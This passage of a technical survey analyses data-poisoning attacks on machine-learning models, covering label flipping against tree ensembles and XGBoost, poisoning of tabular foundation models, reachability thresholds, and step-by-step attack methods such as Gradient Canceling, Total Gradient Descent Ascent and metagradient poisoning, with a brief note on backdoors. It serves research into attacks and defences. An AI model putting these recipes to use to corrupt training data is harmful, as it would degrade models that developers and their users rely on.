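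Each defence raised F1 by an average of 0.15 across Timber and its faster variant, but left it 0.16 to 0.17 below the clean score. Both defences worked almost perfectly on Breast Cancer, where the classes are so distinct that a tree with a single split reaches an F1 of 0.95. They worked worst on Musk2. Relabelling depends on most neighbours having the right label, which is unlikely if the attacker has flipped two-thirds of a class.

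Calzavara and colleagues object that Anisetti and colleagues assumed unrealistic budgets of 10% to 30% of the training set (the tests actually went up to 35%). They treat 10% as the upper limit for a realistic attack. The objection is reasonable when the attacker has to break into a dataset or submit the bad labels one at a time. But their own attacker is also unrealistic, because it knows all the training data and every setting of the model. Random flipping requires none of this knowledge, so the two studies differ in the attacker's strength as well as its budget.

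### How boosting treats a mislabelled point

Boosting looks more exposed to flipped labels than bagging because it gives more weight to the points it gets wrong. After each round, AdaBoost sets the weights so that the points the latest tree misclassified hold exactly half of the total. If 5% of the labels are flipped, and the first tree gets every clean point right and every flipped point wrong, the flipped points hold half the weight in the second round, so each counts 19 times as much as a clean one. In bagging, flipped points make up about 5% of each tree's sample, however badly the other trees fit them.

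Deep trees can limit the damage from flipped labels by isolating the flipped points quickly, after which the weight of those points falls again. Gradient boosting for classification, as in XGBoost, also limits the damage because it normally uses a logistic loss. The pull of a point is then the gap between its label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability, which can't exceed 1. AdaBoost has no such limit, so the weight of a point that it keeps getting wrong can keep growing relative to the others.

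Experiments with random flips do not show a consistent disadvantage for boosting. In Wyner and colleagues' tests, the forest's error rose less than AdaBoost's on three of the six datasets and more on the other three. None of the experiments in this section poisons a forest and a boosted ensemble with the same deliberately chosen flips, so they do not show whether reweighting makes deliberate poisoning more harmful.

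### XGBoost and tabular foundation models

The most useful figures for boosted trees come from a study of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a very large number of tables. To classify rows in a new table, a user gives the model those rows along with labelled ones, and it predicts their labels without further training. An attacker can therefore poison the labelled rows, which take the place of a training set.

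Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three such models and retrained XGBoost on the same poisoned rows. Averaged over 24 datasets, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.4% under one attack and to 84.0% under another. Both attacks flip the labels of existing points:

- The first flips the labels of "hubs", the 15% of points that are most central among their neighbours.
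- The second flips the labels of points close to the boundary between classes, within a margin of 20% of the distance between the class centres. The number of flips therefore depends on the dataset, and the paper does not give it as a share of the data.

Separate runs on the same datasets also included an ordinary neural network trained from scratch on the poisoned rows. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under these two attacks and two others that add rows.

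| Attack | XGBoost | Neural network | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped hubs | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Flipped boundary points | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mislabelled points at class centres | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Added noisy rows | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In the hub attack, XGBoost's accuracy fell by much less than the share of labels flipped, but this probably understates its vulnerability. According to the paper's list of settings, Biloš and colleagues identified the hubs from TabPFNv2's internal representation, so they did not choose the flips to harm XGBoost. They also did not flip the same number of labels at random, which would have shown how much the choice of hubs mattered. They tuned XGBoost with early stopping, so it may not have fitted all the mislabelled points.

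The third attack adds three mislabelled points at the centre of each class, or 1% of the number of rows if that is more. In the linear example with shared and private coordinates, a single mislabelled point with no individual detail was enough to make the model misclassify every new point. Under the third attack, XGBoost lost 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that boosted trees can keep such points from affecting many predictions. The damage is also limited because, with many features, few real points lie close to the centre of their class.

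Biloš and colleagues argue that flipped hubs are especially harmful to TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 because TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among similar rows, and TabICLv2 like a rule that picks the class whose average is nearest. But the evidence is weak, since XGBoost works in neither way and lost more than both. The ordinary neural network lost less, but the margins of error overlap.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between models of these two families. They gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL 2,000 labelled records of network traffic, half of them malicious, and relabelled some of the malicious records as benign. On one dataset, both models were still over 99% accurate at a 10% poisoning fraction. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 had 98.9% accuracy and TabICL 88.2%. On the second dataset, TabPFN-2.5 had 99.6% accuracy at 20% and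 TabICL 86.9%. TabICL's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of six to seven points over five trials.

If the 20% refers to all 2,000 records, as it does in the paper's backdoor tests, the attacker relabelled 400 of the 1,000 malicious ones. That many wrong labels would noticeably shift the average of the benign class, whereas a vote among similar rows changes only where most of the labels are wrong. TabICL's larger loss is consistent with this explanation, although Nassiri and colleagues did not test it. Their experiment provides no evidence on how boosting responds to poisoned labels, because they trained XGBoost on clean labels as a control.

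### When few test points lie near the bad ones

The third premise of the argument for robustness, that few test points lie near the poisoned training points, holds for trees under some of these attacks but not others. One way to compare the attacks is to divide the accuracy lost by the percentage of labels flipped. An attack with a ratio above 1 is effective by Suya and colleagues' criterion.

| Attack | Model | Labels flipped | Points lost per 1% flipped |
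|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, ten classes | Forest | 20% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Random flips, two classes | Forest | 10% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Random flips, two classes | Forest | 35% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Flipped hubs | XGBoost | 15% | 0.3 |
| Timber | Small forest | 10% | 0.8–2.5 |

The premise holds well for mislabelled points at class centres and for random label flips of up to about 10%. It weakens as random flips become common enough to form clusters. Corrupted features are a separate case because the trees have no wrong labels to fit.

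Under Timber, each flipped label can spoil more than its share of predictions. One possible reason is that the attacker picks points where test inputs are common, which violates the third premise. Another is that the flips add up until they change splits high in the tree, which violates the second premise, that training changes predictions only near the bad points. The faster variant is biased toward flips that change only small sub-trees, yet it reduced accuracy on Breast Cancer by 15 points, so many small local changes can together do serious damage. Timber evaluates flips at every level of the tree and reduced accuracy by 25 points, but the experiments do not show how much of the extra damage came from changes higher up.

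## How much poison it takes to produce a chosen bad model

Some neural networks lose little accuracy under heavy poisoning. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, reports that adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of two MNIST networks by only 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points. Either no poisoned data can harm such models much, or researchers have not yet found the data that can. The experiments on trees give reason to doubt the first explanation, because Timber's chosen flips did far more damage than random ones.

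Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) tried to tell the two explanations apart in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* by comparing poisoning with direct editing of a model's weights. On MNIST, their earlier attack added crafted points equal to 3% of the clean set. It shifted a convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original size but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Editing the same network's weights directly lowered accuracy by about 25 points with a shift of 50%. Much more harmful weights therefore exist at a similar distance, and the question is whether training on poisoned data can produce them.

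### Cancelling the clean gradient

Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero. At a bad set of weights w, the clean data usually have a nonzero gradient, which pulls the model back towards better weights. The attacker has to supply points whose gradient cancels that pull. Let g(w) be the average gradient of the clean points at w, h(w) the average gradient of the poisoned points, and ε the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Lu and colleagues call w poisoning reachable if the attacker can choose poisoned points such that

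g(w) + ε h(w) = 0

Whether an attacker can produce a chosen model depends on how large a gradient a single poisoned point can contribute. In least squares this gradient has no limit, as the one-point attack showed, so any positive ε is enough to reach any weights. Penalising large weights does not help, since the attacker can cancel the gradient of the penalty too.

Logistic regression is different. Write each label y as +1 or −1, and let t = y(w·x) be the margin, which is positive when the weights w classify the point in agreement with its label. The gradient at that point is −yx/(1 + eᵗ), and its inner product with w is

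−t / (1 + eᵗ)

Moving the point farther out raises t in the numerator, but the denominator grows exponentially. The ratio t/(1 + eᵗ) therefore has a maximum, about 0.278, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. No poisoned point, however extreme, can bring the inner product below −0.278. Taking the inner product of the cancellation equation with w then gives a minimum amount of poison:

ε ≥ w·g(w) / 0.278

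If w·g(w) is negative, the threshold is zero. A poisoned point is most effective when the target model gives its label a probability of about 78%. If the probability is higher, the point's residual is too small, and if the model misclassifies the point, the point adds to w·g(w) instead of offsetting it.

Suppose w·g(w) is 0.0139 for some target. The threshold is 0.0139/0.278, or 5%, so an attacker facing 10,000 clean points must add at least 500, whatever features and labels they choose. If the features have no limits, 500 are also enough. The attacker can give every added point the label +1 and the same features, equal to about 92 times the average clean gradient. Because the logistic loss is convex, the target weights then minimise the loss on the combined data.

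The inner product measures how fast the clean loss would rise as all the target's weights scaled up together. It is large when the target is confidently wrong. A clean point with a margin of −3 contributes 2.86 to the average, while one with a margin of +3 contributes −0.14.

### The threshold applies to weights, not accuracy

Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points on a line. The points at −1 and 1 are positive and the point at 0 is negative. Logistic regression with an intercept cannot separate them, so it gives every position a two-thirds probability of being positive. If the attacker wants to raise this probability to four-fifths, the threshold for poison is about 67% of the clean data. Two extra positive points at 0 would be enough, since four of the five points would then be positive. But the model classifies every position as positive both before and after the attack,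 so the poison changes no predicted labels.

The same mismatch can help the attacker. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier usually lowers the threshold but changes no predictions, because they depend only on the sign of the score. As the weights shrink towards zero, so does the threshold. An attacker who cares only about predictions can therefore aim for a less confident version of the same bad model and reach it with as little poison as desired, provided that the feature values can grow roughly in inverse proportion to ε.

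The threshold is an exact limit for a particular set of weights, but it doesn't set a minimum on the poison needed for a given loss of accuracy. It also cannot explain why logistic regression resisted poisoning on some of the datasets Suya and colleagues tested. Their experiment with brighter pixels suggests that the limits on feature values were the reason.

Turning reachability into a limit on accuracy would require searching all bad sets of weights for the one that needs the least poison. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be computationally infeasible. A narrower version of the problem is also hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels and wants to alter the prediction for one test point. They prove that finding a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete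 even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm can solve every large case efficiently. They instead compute lower and upper bounds on robustness.

### The Gradient Canceling attack

The definition of reachability also suggests a way to build an attack. Gradient Canceling, which refines an earlier method of Koh and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Choose the bad target weights. Lu and colleagues took them from the method that edits weights directly.
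2. Compute the average gradient of the clean data at those weights.
3. Take a random sample of clean points as the first version of the poison.
4. Add the gradients of the clean and poisoned data, and change the poisoned features slightly in the direction that shortens the sum. The labels stay the same.
5. If the features have limits, move any value outside them back to the nearest permitted one.
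6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the sum stops shrinking.

The target weights do not change during the search, so the attacker never has to retrain the model. This avoids the nested optimisation problem that makes most poisoning attacks require so much computation. The attacker needs to know the clean data and the model's architecture.

On small problems with two classes, the threshold predicted success well. In one test, logistic regression correctly classified all 200 points in a two-dimensional dataset, and the attack aimed for a range of target weights that misclassified every point. Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy to zero when ε was at or above the target's threshold, but failed to reach the target when ε was lower. The results were similar on data with ten features and on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. The prediction became less precise as the number of features grew, which Lu and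 colleagues attribute to harder optimisation.

### Thresholds for ten classes and for neural networks

With more than two classes, a single point can have more influence. The two-class constant, 0.278, is the value of Lambert's W function at 1/e. For c classes the constant is W((c − 1)/e), which is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200. The threshold is therefore lower than the two-class formula would give, by a factor of about 4 for ten classes and 11 for 200.

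For a neural network, the formula uses only the weights of the last layer. All the gradients in the earlier layers must also cancel, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a network's target may be unreachable even when ε exceeds the threshold.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless use the two-class formula for the thresholds in their main experiments, because they found these thresholds more informative about when the attack succeeds. The table gives both these thresholds and the lower ones calculated from the actual number of classes. Thresholds and poisoning fractions are percentages of the clean training set, and losses are percentage-point drops in test accuracy after retraining from scratch. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

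| Dataset and model | Loss if weights are edited directly | Two-class threshold | Threshold for actual classes | Loss at 3% poison | Loss at 10% poison | Loss at two-class threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 115% | 29% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 20.0 | 248% | 63% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 98% | 25% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
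| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 129% | 33% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 108% | 10% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

Poisoning at the two-class threshold did nearly as much damage as editing the weights directly. In separate tests on MNIST, ε was fixed at 100%, below the targets' two-class thresholds, and the combined gradient never reached zero.

But the two-class figure is not a true minimum for ten classes. In another test, Lu and colleagues targeted a logistic regression model that their earlier attack had produced with 100% poison. The two-class formula gives that model a threshold of 233%, more than twice what the attack had used. The ten-class formula gives 59%, which is consistent with the attack having produced the model at 100%.

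The threshold is also a poor guide to how much harm a smaller attack can do. For logistic regression, 10% poison, about a third of even the lower threshold, caused 90% of the target's accuracy loss. For ResNet-18, 3% poison caused almost two-thirds of the loss. Retraining did not reach the exact target weights, but it ended at weights that were nearly as harmful.

Changing the target to half the original weights made the attacks stronger still. At 3% poison, the loss rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 9.3 for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 12.0 for the convolutional network. Much of these models' apparent resistance was therefore due to weak attacks, as later attacks confirm for neural networks.

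### Keeping the pixels within range

In the main results, some poisoned images had pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to that range, the attack on the three MNIST models did roughly half to two-thirds as much damage at 3% poison, and sometimes less than half at 10%.

| MNIST model | Loss at 3%, clipped | Loss at 10%, clipped |
|---|---|---|
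| Logistic regression | 11.3 | 26.8 |
| Fully connected network | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Convolutional network | 5.9 | 12.5 |

By Suya and colleagues' criterion, the clipped attack was barely effective against the fully connected network at 3% poison and ineffective at 10%, but it was effective against the convolutional network at both levels. Sever, a defence that removes data points with outlying gradients, recovered only one to two percentage points of accuracy against the clipped attack at 3%.

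These experiments added poison to an intact training set. Replacing clean images with poison instead increased the loss at 3% by at most 0.25 points. But the replaced images were chosen at random, and an attacker who replaced the most useful ones might do more damage.

### Where training ends

For logistic regression, a reachable set of weights is a minimum of the loss, and training to convergence will end there if the minimum is unique. A neural network's loss can have many stationary points. Some are not minima, and training may never come near others from its random starting weights. The definition of reachability does not distinguish between these points, although Lu and colleagues note that one could add a requirement on curvature or stability.

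The retraining tests are somewhat reassuring, since the networks lost about as much accuracy as expected from the target weights. But the tests used the same random seed for every attack, and a similar loss of accuracy does not show that training reached those weights.

A rough count also suggests that capacity makes it harder to reach an exact set of target weights. To cancel the gradient at those weights, the poisoned data must satisfy one equation per weight, or about 11 million for ResNet-18. Lu and colleagues trained on 35,000 CIFAR-10 images, so 3% poison is 1,050 images with 3,072 adjustable values each, or 3.2 million values. With far fewer adjustable values than equations, the attacker can't cancel the gradient exactly for most choices of weights. This does not protect accuracy, because the attacker can pick different bad weights or settle for approximate cancellation.

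*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead defines the attacker's objective in terms of the model that training produces. It assumes that the attacker knows the parameters at every training step and that poisoning does not change the order in which training uses the examples. This addresses the gap between a stationary point and the end of training, but the answer then depends on one particular training run.

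The threshold may still be useful for comparing targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study attacks that try to make a network give one test image a particular wrong label. They approximate the required weights with a single gradient step from the clean model, then compute the threshold for those weights. They report that this threshold helps predict, without running any attack, which wrong labels are easiest to induce. Their results concern targeted poisoning, so they do not establish a limit on availability attacks.

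### Hoang's argument that more parameters help the attacker

Hoang argues that among models trained with a defence called robust gradient averaging, larger ones are easier to poison. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the examples, so one enormous gradient can dominate. A robust method limits each example's influence. The clipped mean shortens any gradient longer than a set length before averaging. The geometric median finds the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With either method, a minority of poisoned examples cannot make the combined gradient arbitrarily large.

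The attacker may nevertheless be able to choose where training stops. Let H be the number of honest points, P the number of poisoned points and D the number of parameters. Hoang's theorem covers linear and logistic regression under these conditions:

- The honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in any direction.
- D ≥ 1,024
- H ≥ 6,272 D ln D
- D ≥ 169 (H/P)²

For any target weights, there is then a probability of at least 1 − 2/D that some set of P poisoned points makes those weights a stationary point of the robust training method.

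This happens because each honest gradient lies along its example's feature vector, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction that would improve the weights. The geometric median gives every gradient one unit of pull, whatever its length, and only about 1/√D of each honest gradient's pull is in the useful direction. The honest data therefore supply a systematic pull of about H/√D. An attacker can coordinate the poisoned points to resist a pull of up to P, so the attack succeeds when P exceeds H/√D, or equivalently when D exceeds (H/P)². The factor of 169 comes from the constants in the proof.

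In a simple attack on linear regression trained with the geometric median of gradients, the attacker draws features from the same distribution as the honest data and labels each point with the target model's prediction. Each poisoned gradient is then zero at the target model. With P poisoned points, the geometric median is also zero there as long as the unit vectors of the honest gradients sum to a vector of length at most P.

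Hoang also infers that label flipping should be about √D times less harmful in high dimensions than an attack that controls the features. The geometric-median attack is an exception, because it needs no special features and works through the labels alone.

The proof for logistic regression has a gap. It uses a lemma stating that an attacker can find an example with any desired gradient, which is true for least squares but not for logistic regression. With a single feature and a weight of 1, for instance, no example has a gradient below −0.278. The result for the geometric median still holds, because an example whose features are all zero has a zero gradient, but the proof for the clipped mean does not cover every target.

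### How much data the theorem needs

At 100 honest points for each poisoned one, the last condition requires at least 1.69 million parameters (169 × 100²). Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if they are trained partly on web data. But with 1.69 million parameters, the third condition requires about 150 billion honest points and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. That is roughly 90,000 honest points per parameter, so the theorem's main case is heavily underparameterised.

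Hoang states that the result extends to smaller honest datasets if P ≥ 728√(H ln D). The proof's final inequality gives a constant of about 1,030, because the stated figure leaves out a factor of √2. Even with 728, if there are as many parameters as honest points (D = H), the condition requires more poisoned points than honest ones until H reaches about 8.5 million. One poisoned point per 100 honest ones is enough only when H reaches about 136 billion. The corrected constant roughly doubles both values of H.

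These figures exaggerate how much data the attack really needs. For the geometric median, the exact requirement is that the honest unit gradients add up to a vector no longer than P. If the features follow a normal distribution and the honest labels have no noise, the typical length of that vector in high dimensions is about

√(H + 0.64 H²/D)

With 10,000 honest points and 10,000 parameters, this is 128, so an attacker would need about that many poisoned points, or 1.3% of the honest data, to make a chosen set of weights stationary. The theorem's constants are too loose to prove this, but its central idea seems to apply at ordinary scales.

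Again, the theorem shows that the chosen weights can be made stationary, but it does not determine whether training will reach them. In the same noise-free setting, the correct weights are also stationary, because every honest gradient is zero there and the honest points are in the majority. If the model is overparameterised, weights that fit all the honest and poisoned points are stationary too.

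Real features also differ from those Hoang assumes. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so feature vectors favour some directions over others. Honest gradients could then align with each other more than random directions would, which would make the attack harder.

### Experiments with fewer dimensions

If extra parameters help the attacker, removing some should make a model safer. Hoang tested this with 5,000 unpoisoned synthetic examples, which had 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The features were ordered by importance, and the model used only the first d. Training used two other robust methods that the theorem doesn't cover. One takes the median of each coordinate of the gradients, and the other discards the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging.

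As d increased, the error under poisoning first fell and then rose, eventually exceeding that of a model with all weights at zero. The best d was smaller when there was more poison. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned inputs among 5,002 did serious harm. At that ratio, (H/P)² is 6.25 million, far above the number of parameters, so a model can be well below the theorem's limit and still be unsafe.

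Hoang then trained a linear classifier on d random features of each image in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which amounts to training a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. With poison equal to at most 1% of the data, the loss on held-out images again fell and then rose as d grew, and the largest models did very badly.

These experiments test data poisoning only indirectly, because the attacker injected gradients instead of data. An injected gradient can change at every step to oppose the current weights, while a poisoned image is fixed before training starts and its pixel values are limited. Hoang justifies the substitution with the lemma that fails for logistic regression. The logistic model on synthetic data also overfitted without any poison, so poisoning does not account for all of its rising error. On the image datasets, the reported measure was cross-entropy, which penalises confident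 mistakes heavily and can rise much faster than the error rate.

Hoang suggests, but does not prove, that a similar limit applies to neural networks, with D growing in proportion to the number of classes times (H/P)². A network's gradients do not point in uniformly random directions, and Hoang expects any such limit to begin at larger values of D. Wang and colleagues' finding that very wide networks lost accuracy under poisoning is consistent with Hoang's suggestion, although they did not use robust averaging.

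Capacity can help a backdoor attacker more directly, because the damage only has to appear on inputs that carry the trigger, and a model can learn it by fitting the poisoned points locally. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, models wide networks as kernel regression and considers m nearly identical poisoned examples. Their effect on an input with the trigger is proportional to m/(c + km), where k is the kernel's value for two identical poisoned examples and c grows with the penalty on complex fits. With k = 1 and ten poisoned examples, the effect is half its maximum when c = 10 and 91% of it when c = 1. A model that fits its training data more closely therefore learns the backdoor from fewer examples. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a penalty that limited how closely the networks could fit their data made backdoors less successful but also reduced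 clean accuracy.

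## Accuracy-lowering attacks on neural networks

In 2022, the strongest published attack on a CIFAR-10 network added 3% poisoned data and lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. In 2025, another attack replaced 2.5% of the training images and lowered accuracy by 14.4 points, while keeping every pixel value within the normal range. By then, attackers had become much better at calculating how a change to a training image affects the model after retraining.

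### Predicting the result of retraining

Gradient Canceling avoids retraining because the attacker fixes the bad weights in advance. An attacker without target weights has to solve the nested (two-level) problem directly. Let w\*(p) be the weights that minimise the training loss f on the clean data and poison p together. The attacker wants to maximise L, the loss of these weights on clean validation data.

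L doesn't contain p, so if the attacker holds the weights fixed, changing the poison has no effect on L at all. The effect comes entirely through the weights:

dL/dp = (∂L/∂w) · (dw\*/dp)

To find the second factor, note that the gradient of f is zero at w\* and must stay zero as p changes. This gives

dw\*/dp = −(f_ww)⁻¹ f_wp

where f_ww is the curvature of the training loss, and f_wp measures how a change in the poison alters the gradient on the weights.

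Adding a point at x = 1 with label p to the earlier example of 100 clean points on the line y = x gives a curvature of 101. Raising p by 1 lowers the gradient by 1, so the slope rises by 1/101. Moving the label from 1 to −1 therefore lowers the slope by 2/101, to about 0.98, as before.

The same formula is hard to compute and unreliable for a neural network. It requires inverting the curvature matrix, which has more than 10¹⁴ entries for ResNet-18 and may have no inverse because the loss is flat in many directions. Training also stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and a small change in the data can lead it towards a different one.

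### From back-gradient attacks to Total Gradient Descent Ascent

The back-gradient attack (Muñoz-González et al., 2017) estimates the effect of poison by tracing it through a limited number of training steps. It looked effective on 1,000 MNIST images. When Lu et al. (2022) ran it on the full dataset with 3% added poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.37 percentage points for a fully connected network and 0.09 for a convolutional network. Because the method crafts poisoned points one at a time, the attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about three months.

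An attacker can use less computation by searching for points that raise the training loss on clean and poisoned data combined. This avoids the two-level problem, but a point that is hard to fit does not necessarily harm predictions on new inputs. When Lu and colleagues tried this approach on the convolutional network, accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

Their own attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent, uses the formula for dw\*/dp but never builds the curvature matrix. It relies on a standard method, conjugate gradient, that needs only the product of the matrix with a vector, which software can compute directly. The attack works as follows:

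1. Train a second network, the generator, to reproduce clean images from the images and their labels.
2. Use the generator to turn a sample of clean images into poisoned ones, leaving the labels unchanged.
3. Change the generator's weights in the direction that most increases the validation loss, taking into account how the developer's model will respond.
4. Train the developer's model for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned data.
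5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train a new model from scratch on the final data to measure the damage.

The generator produces all the poisoned images together, so the computation required does not grow with their number. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 3% added poison. The "earlier attack" is back-gradient for MNIST, and for CIFAR-10 it is MetaPoison, a targeted attack adapted to lower accuracy.

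| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Flipped labels | Earlier attack | Total Gradient Descent Ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

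By Suya and colleagues' criterion, the new attack failed on MNIST but succeeded on CIFAR-10. Raising the poisoning budget from 3% to 10% increased the accuracy loss on ResNet-18 only from 5.54 to 6.28 points, according to Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper.

Two variations of the attack on the fully connected network suggest that the quality of the optimisation limited the damage. The standard attack lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. This loss fell to 0.02 points when the attacker never updated the developer's model during the attack. It rose to 1.71 when the attacker took 20 steps for each step of the developer's model, which required about ten times as much computation as the standard version. The standard attack already took 162 hours on eight processors for ResNet-18, so few people could have explored much further.

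The attacker also needs a reasonable guess at the developer's model. Poison designed for logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. Poison designed for the convolutional network transferred much better, lowering accuracy by 1.47 points for the fully connected network and 3.22 points for logistic regression.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

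In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate through it, without assuming that training ends at a minimum. The resulting metagradient shows the attacker how a small change to any pixel of any poisoned image would alter the trained model's validation loss.

The calculation first finds how the validation loss depends on the final weights, then on the weights one training step earlier, and so on back to the start. Along the way, it adds the effect of the poisoned images used in each step. The result is exact for the training run that took place, so the calculation does not need the inverse of the curvature matrix.

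The obstacle is memory, because the backward calculation needs the model's weights from every training step. At four bytes per weight, one copy of ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes, so storing 10,000 steps would take about 450 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's other variables. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, keeps only a few copies. It divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start of each. To recover weights from inside a segment, it repeats the training from the saved point, dividing the segment further in the same way. Training must be deterministic so that the repeated steps give identical weights.

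With ten segments at each level, a run of 10,000 steps has four levels. REPLAY then stores about 40 copies instead of 10,000 and performs the equivalent of five training runs. The backward steps also require two to three times as much computation as those in normal training.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use gradients taken through training in their attack on regression models. They adjust both the features and the target values of points that replace clean ones.

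### Why training had to be smoother

Exact metagradients were almost useless for standard training procedures, and many were infinite. This can happen when training repeatedly magnifies small differences. If each of 1,000 training steps enlarges a difference by 5%, it grows by a factor of about 10²¹. The gradient is then correct for an infinitesimal change to a pixel, but it doesn't predict the effect of a change large enough to matter.

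Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training procedures that respond more predictably to changes in the data. To test a procedure, they use it to train a small residual network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 three times: without added noise, with a small amount of random noise added to 1,000 training images, and with twice that amount. If a weight rises when the noise is first added, it should rise again when the noise is doubled. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the average agreement across all weights, with larger changes counting more.

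Standard procedures scored poorly, but a few changes to the network and its training raised the score:

- Make the network wider.
- Put batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, before each nonlinear function instead of after it.
- Shrink the outputs of the last layer, by a factor of ten in the poisoning experiments.
- Replace max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, with average pooling. A tiny change can switch which value is largest, whereas an average changes gradually.

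The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones but much easier to attack, because following the metagradient raised their validation loss further. Since width improved the score, extra capacity may help an attacker search for harmful data. This mechanism differs from Hoang's, in which extra dimensions weaken the influence of the honest data.

### 1,000 poisoned images out of 40,000

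For the poisoning test, Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images for the attacker to use and 10,000 test images that the attacker never saw. The attacker replaced 1,000 of the training images (2.5%) with poisoned ones. At each iteration, the attack trained a new model from random weights on freshly shuffled data and computed the metagradient. It then moved every poisoned pixel a fixed amount in the harmful direction and clipped it to the valid range.

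Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, so the error rate almost tripled. A single-layer network trained on clean data is more accurate, at 83%. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limits.

A real attacker cannot make the developer use a smoother training procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues added the same poisoned images to the training set of a corresponding standard procedure. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack could not have found these images using the standard procedure's own gradients, because that procedure responds too roughly to changes in the data, but this roughness did not protect the model once the images were in the training set.

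For each 1% of the data poisoned, the attack lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on the smooth procedure and 4.1 on the standard one, both far above the threshold of 1. If each poisoned image had affected only its own share of predictions, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier, the total loss would have been about 2.5 points. Either the network did not fit the poisoned images, or fitting them changed its predictions on many others. Test accuracy alone does not show which happened, and 12 passes through the data may have been too few for the network to fit every poisoned image.

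The attacker in this experiment knew the training data and almost the whole training procedure, and the standard procedure closely resembled the smooth one. The result therefore does not establish that the poison would transfer to a very different network. The method also optimises the labels, which can be any valid probability distribution. A poisoned image could be labelled 60% cat and 40% truck, which most labelled datasets would not allow. However, the attacker did not choose which images to replace, and a careful choice might do more harm.

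### Fresh poison at every training step

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing with only 1% poisoned data. Their attacker is much stronger in one respect, because it sees the model's current weights at every training step and makes new poisoned images in response. It does not see the clean images in the current batch, but it estimates their gradient from a separate set of similar images.

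At each step, the attacker computes a gradient that would harm the model, then starts from arbitrary images and adjusts their pixels until their gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one. Privacy attacks use the same technique, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private training images from gradients. Unlike in a privacy attack, there may be no image that produces a matching gradient, since an image has 3,072 adjustable values and the network has 1.6 million weights.

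The most successful harmful gradient came from an older attack called Little is Enough, which takes the average clean gradient and shifts each coordinate by a multiple of how much that coordinate normally varies. When 1% of every batch was poisoned and the model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, three of four runs on CIFAR-10 diverged, although every poisoned image had valid pixel values.

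The 1% figure is not comparable with the fractions in other attacks, because an attacker who makes new images throughout 50 passes through the data contributes about half as many different images as the clean training set contains. The attack is possible when outsiders can see the current model and supply data during training, as in some collaborative projects. It does not apply to someone who posts images on the web and waits for a developer to collect them.

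Several settings resisted at least partly:

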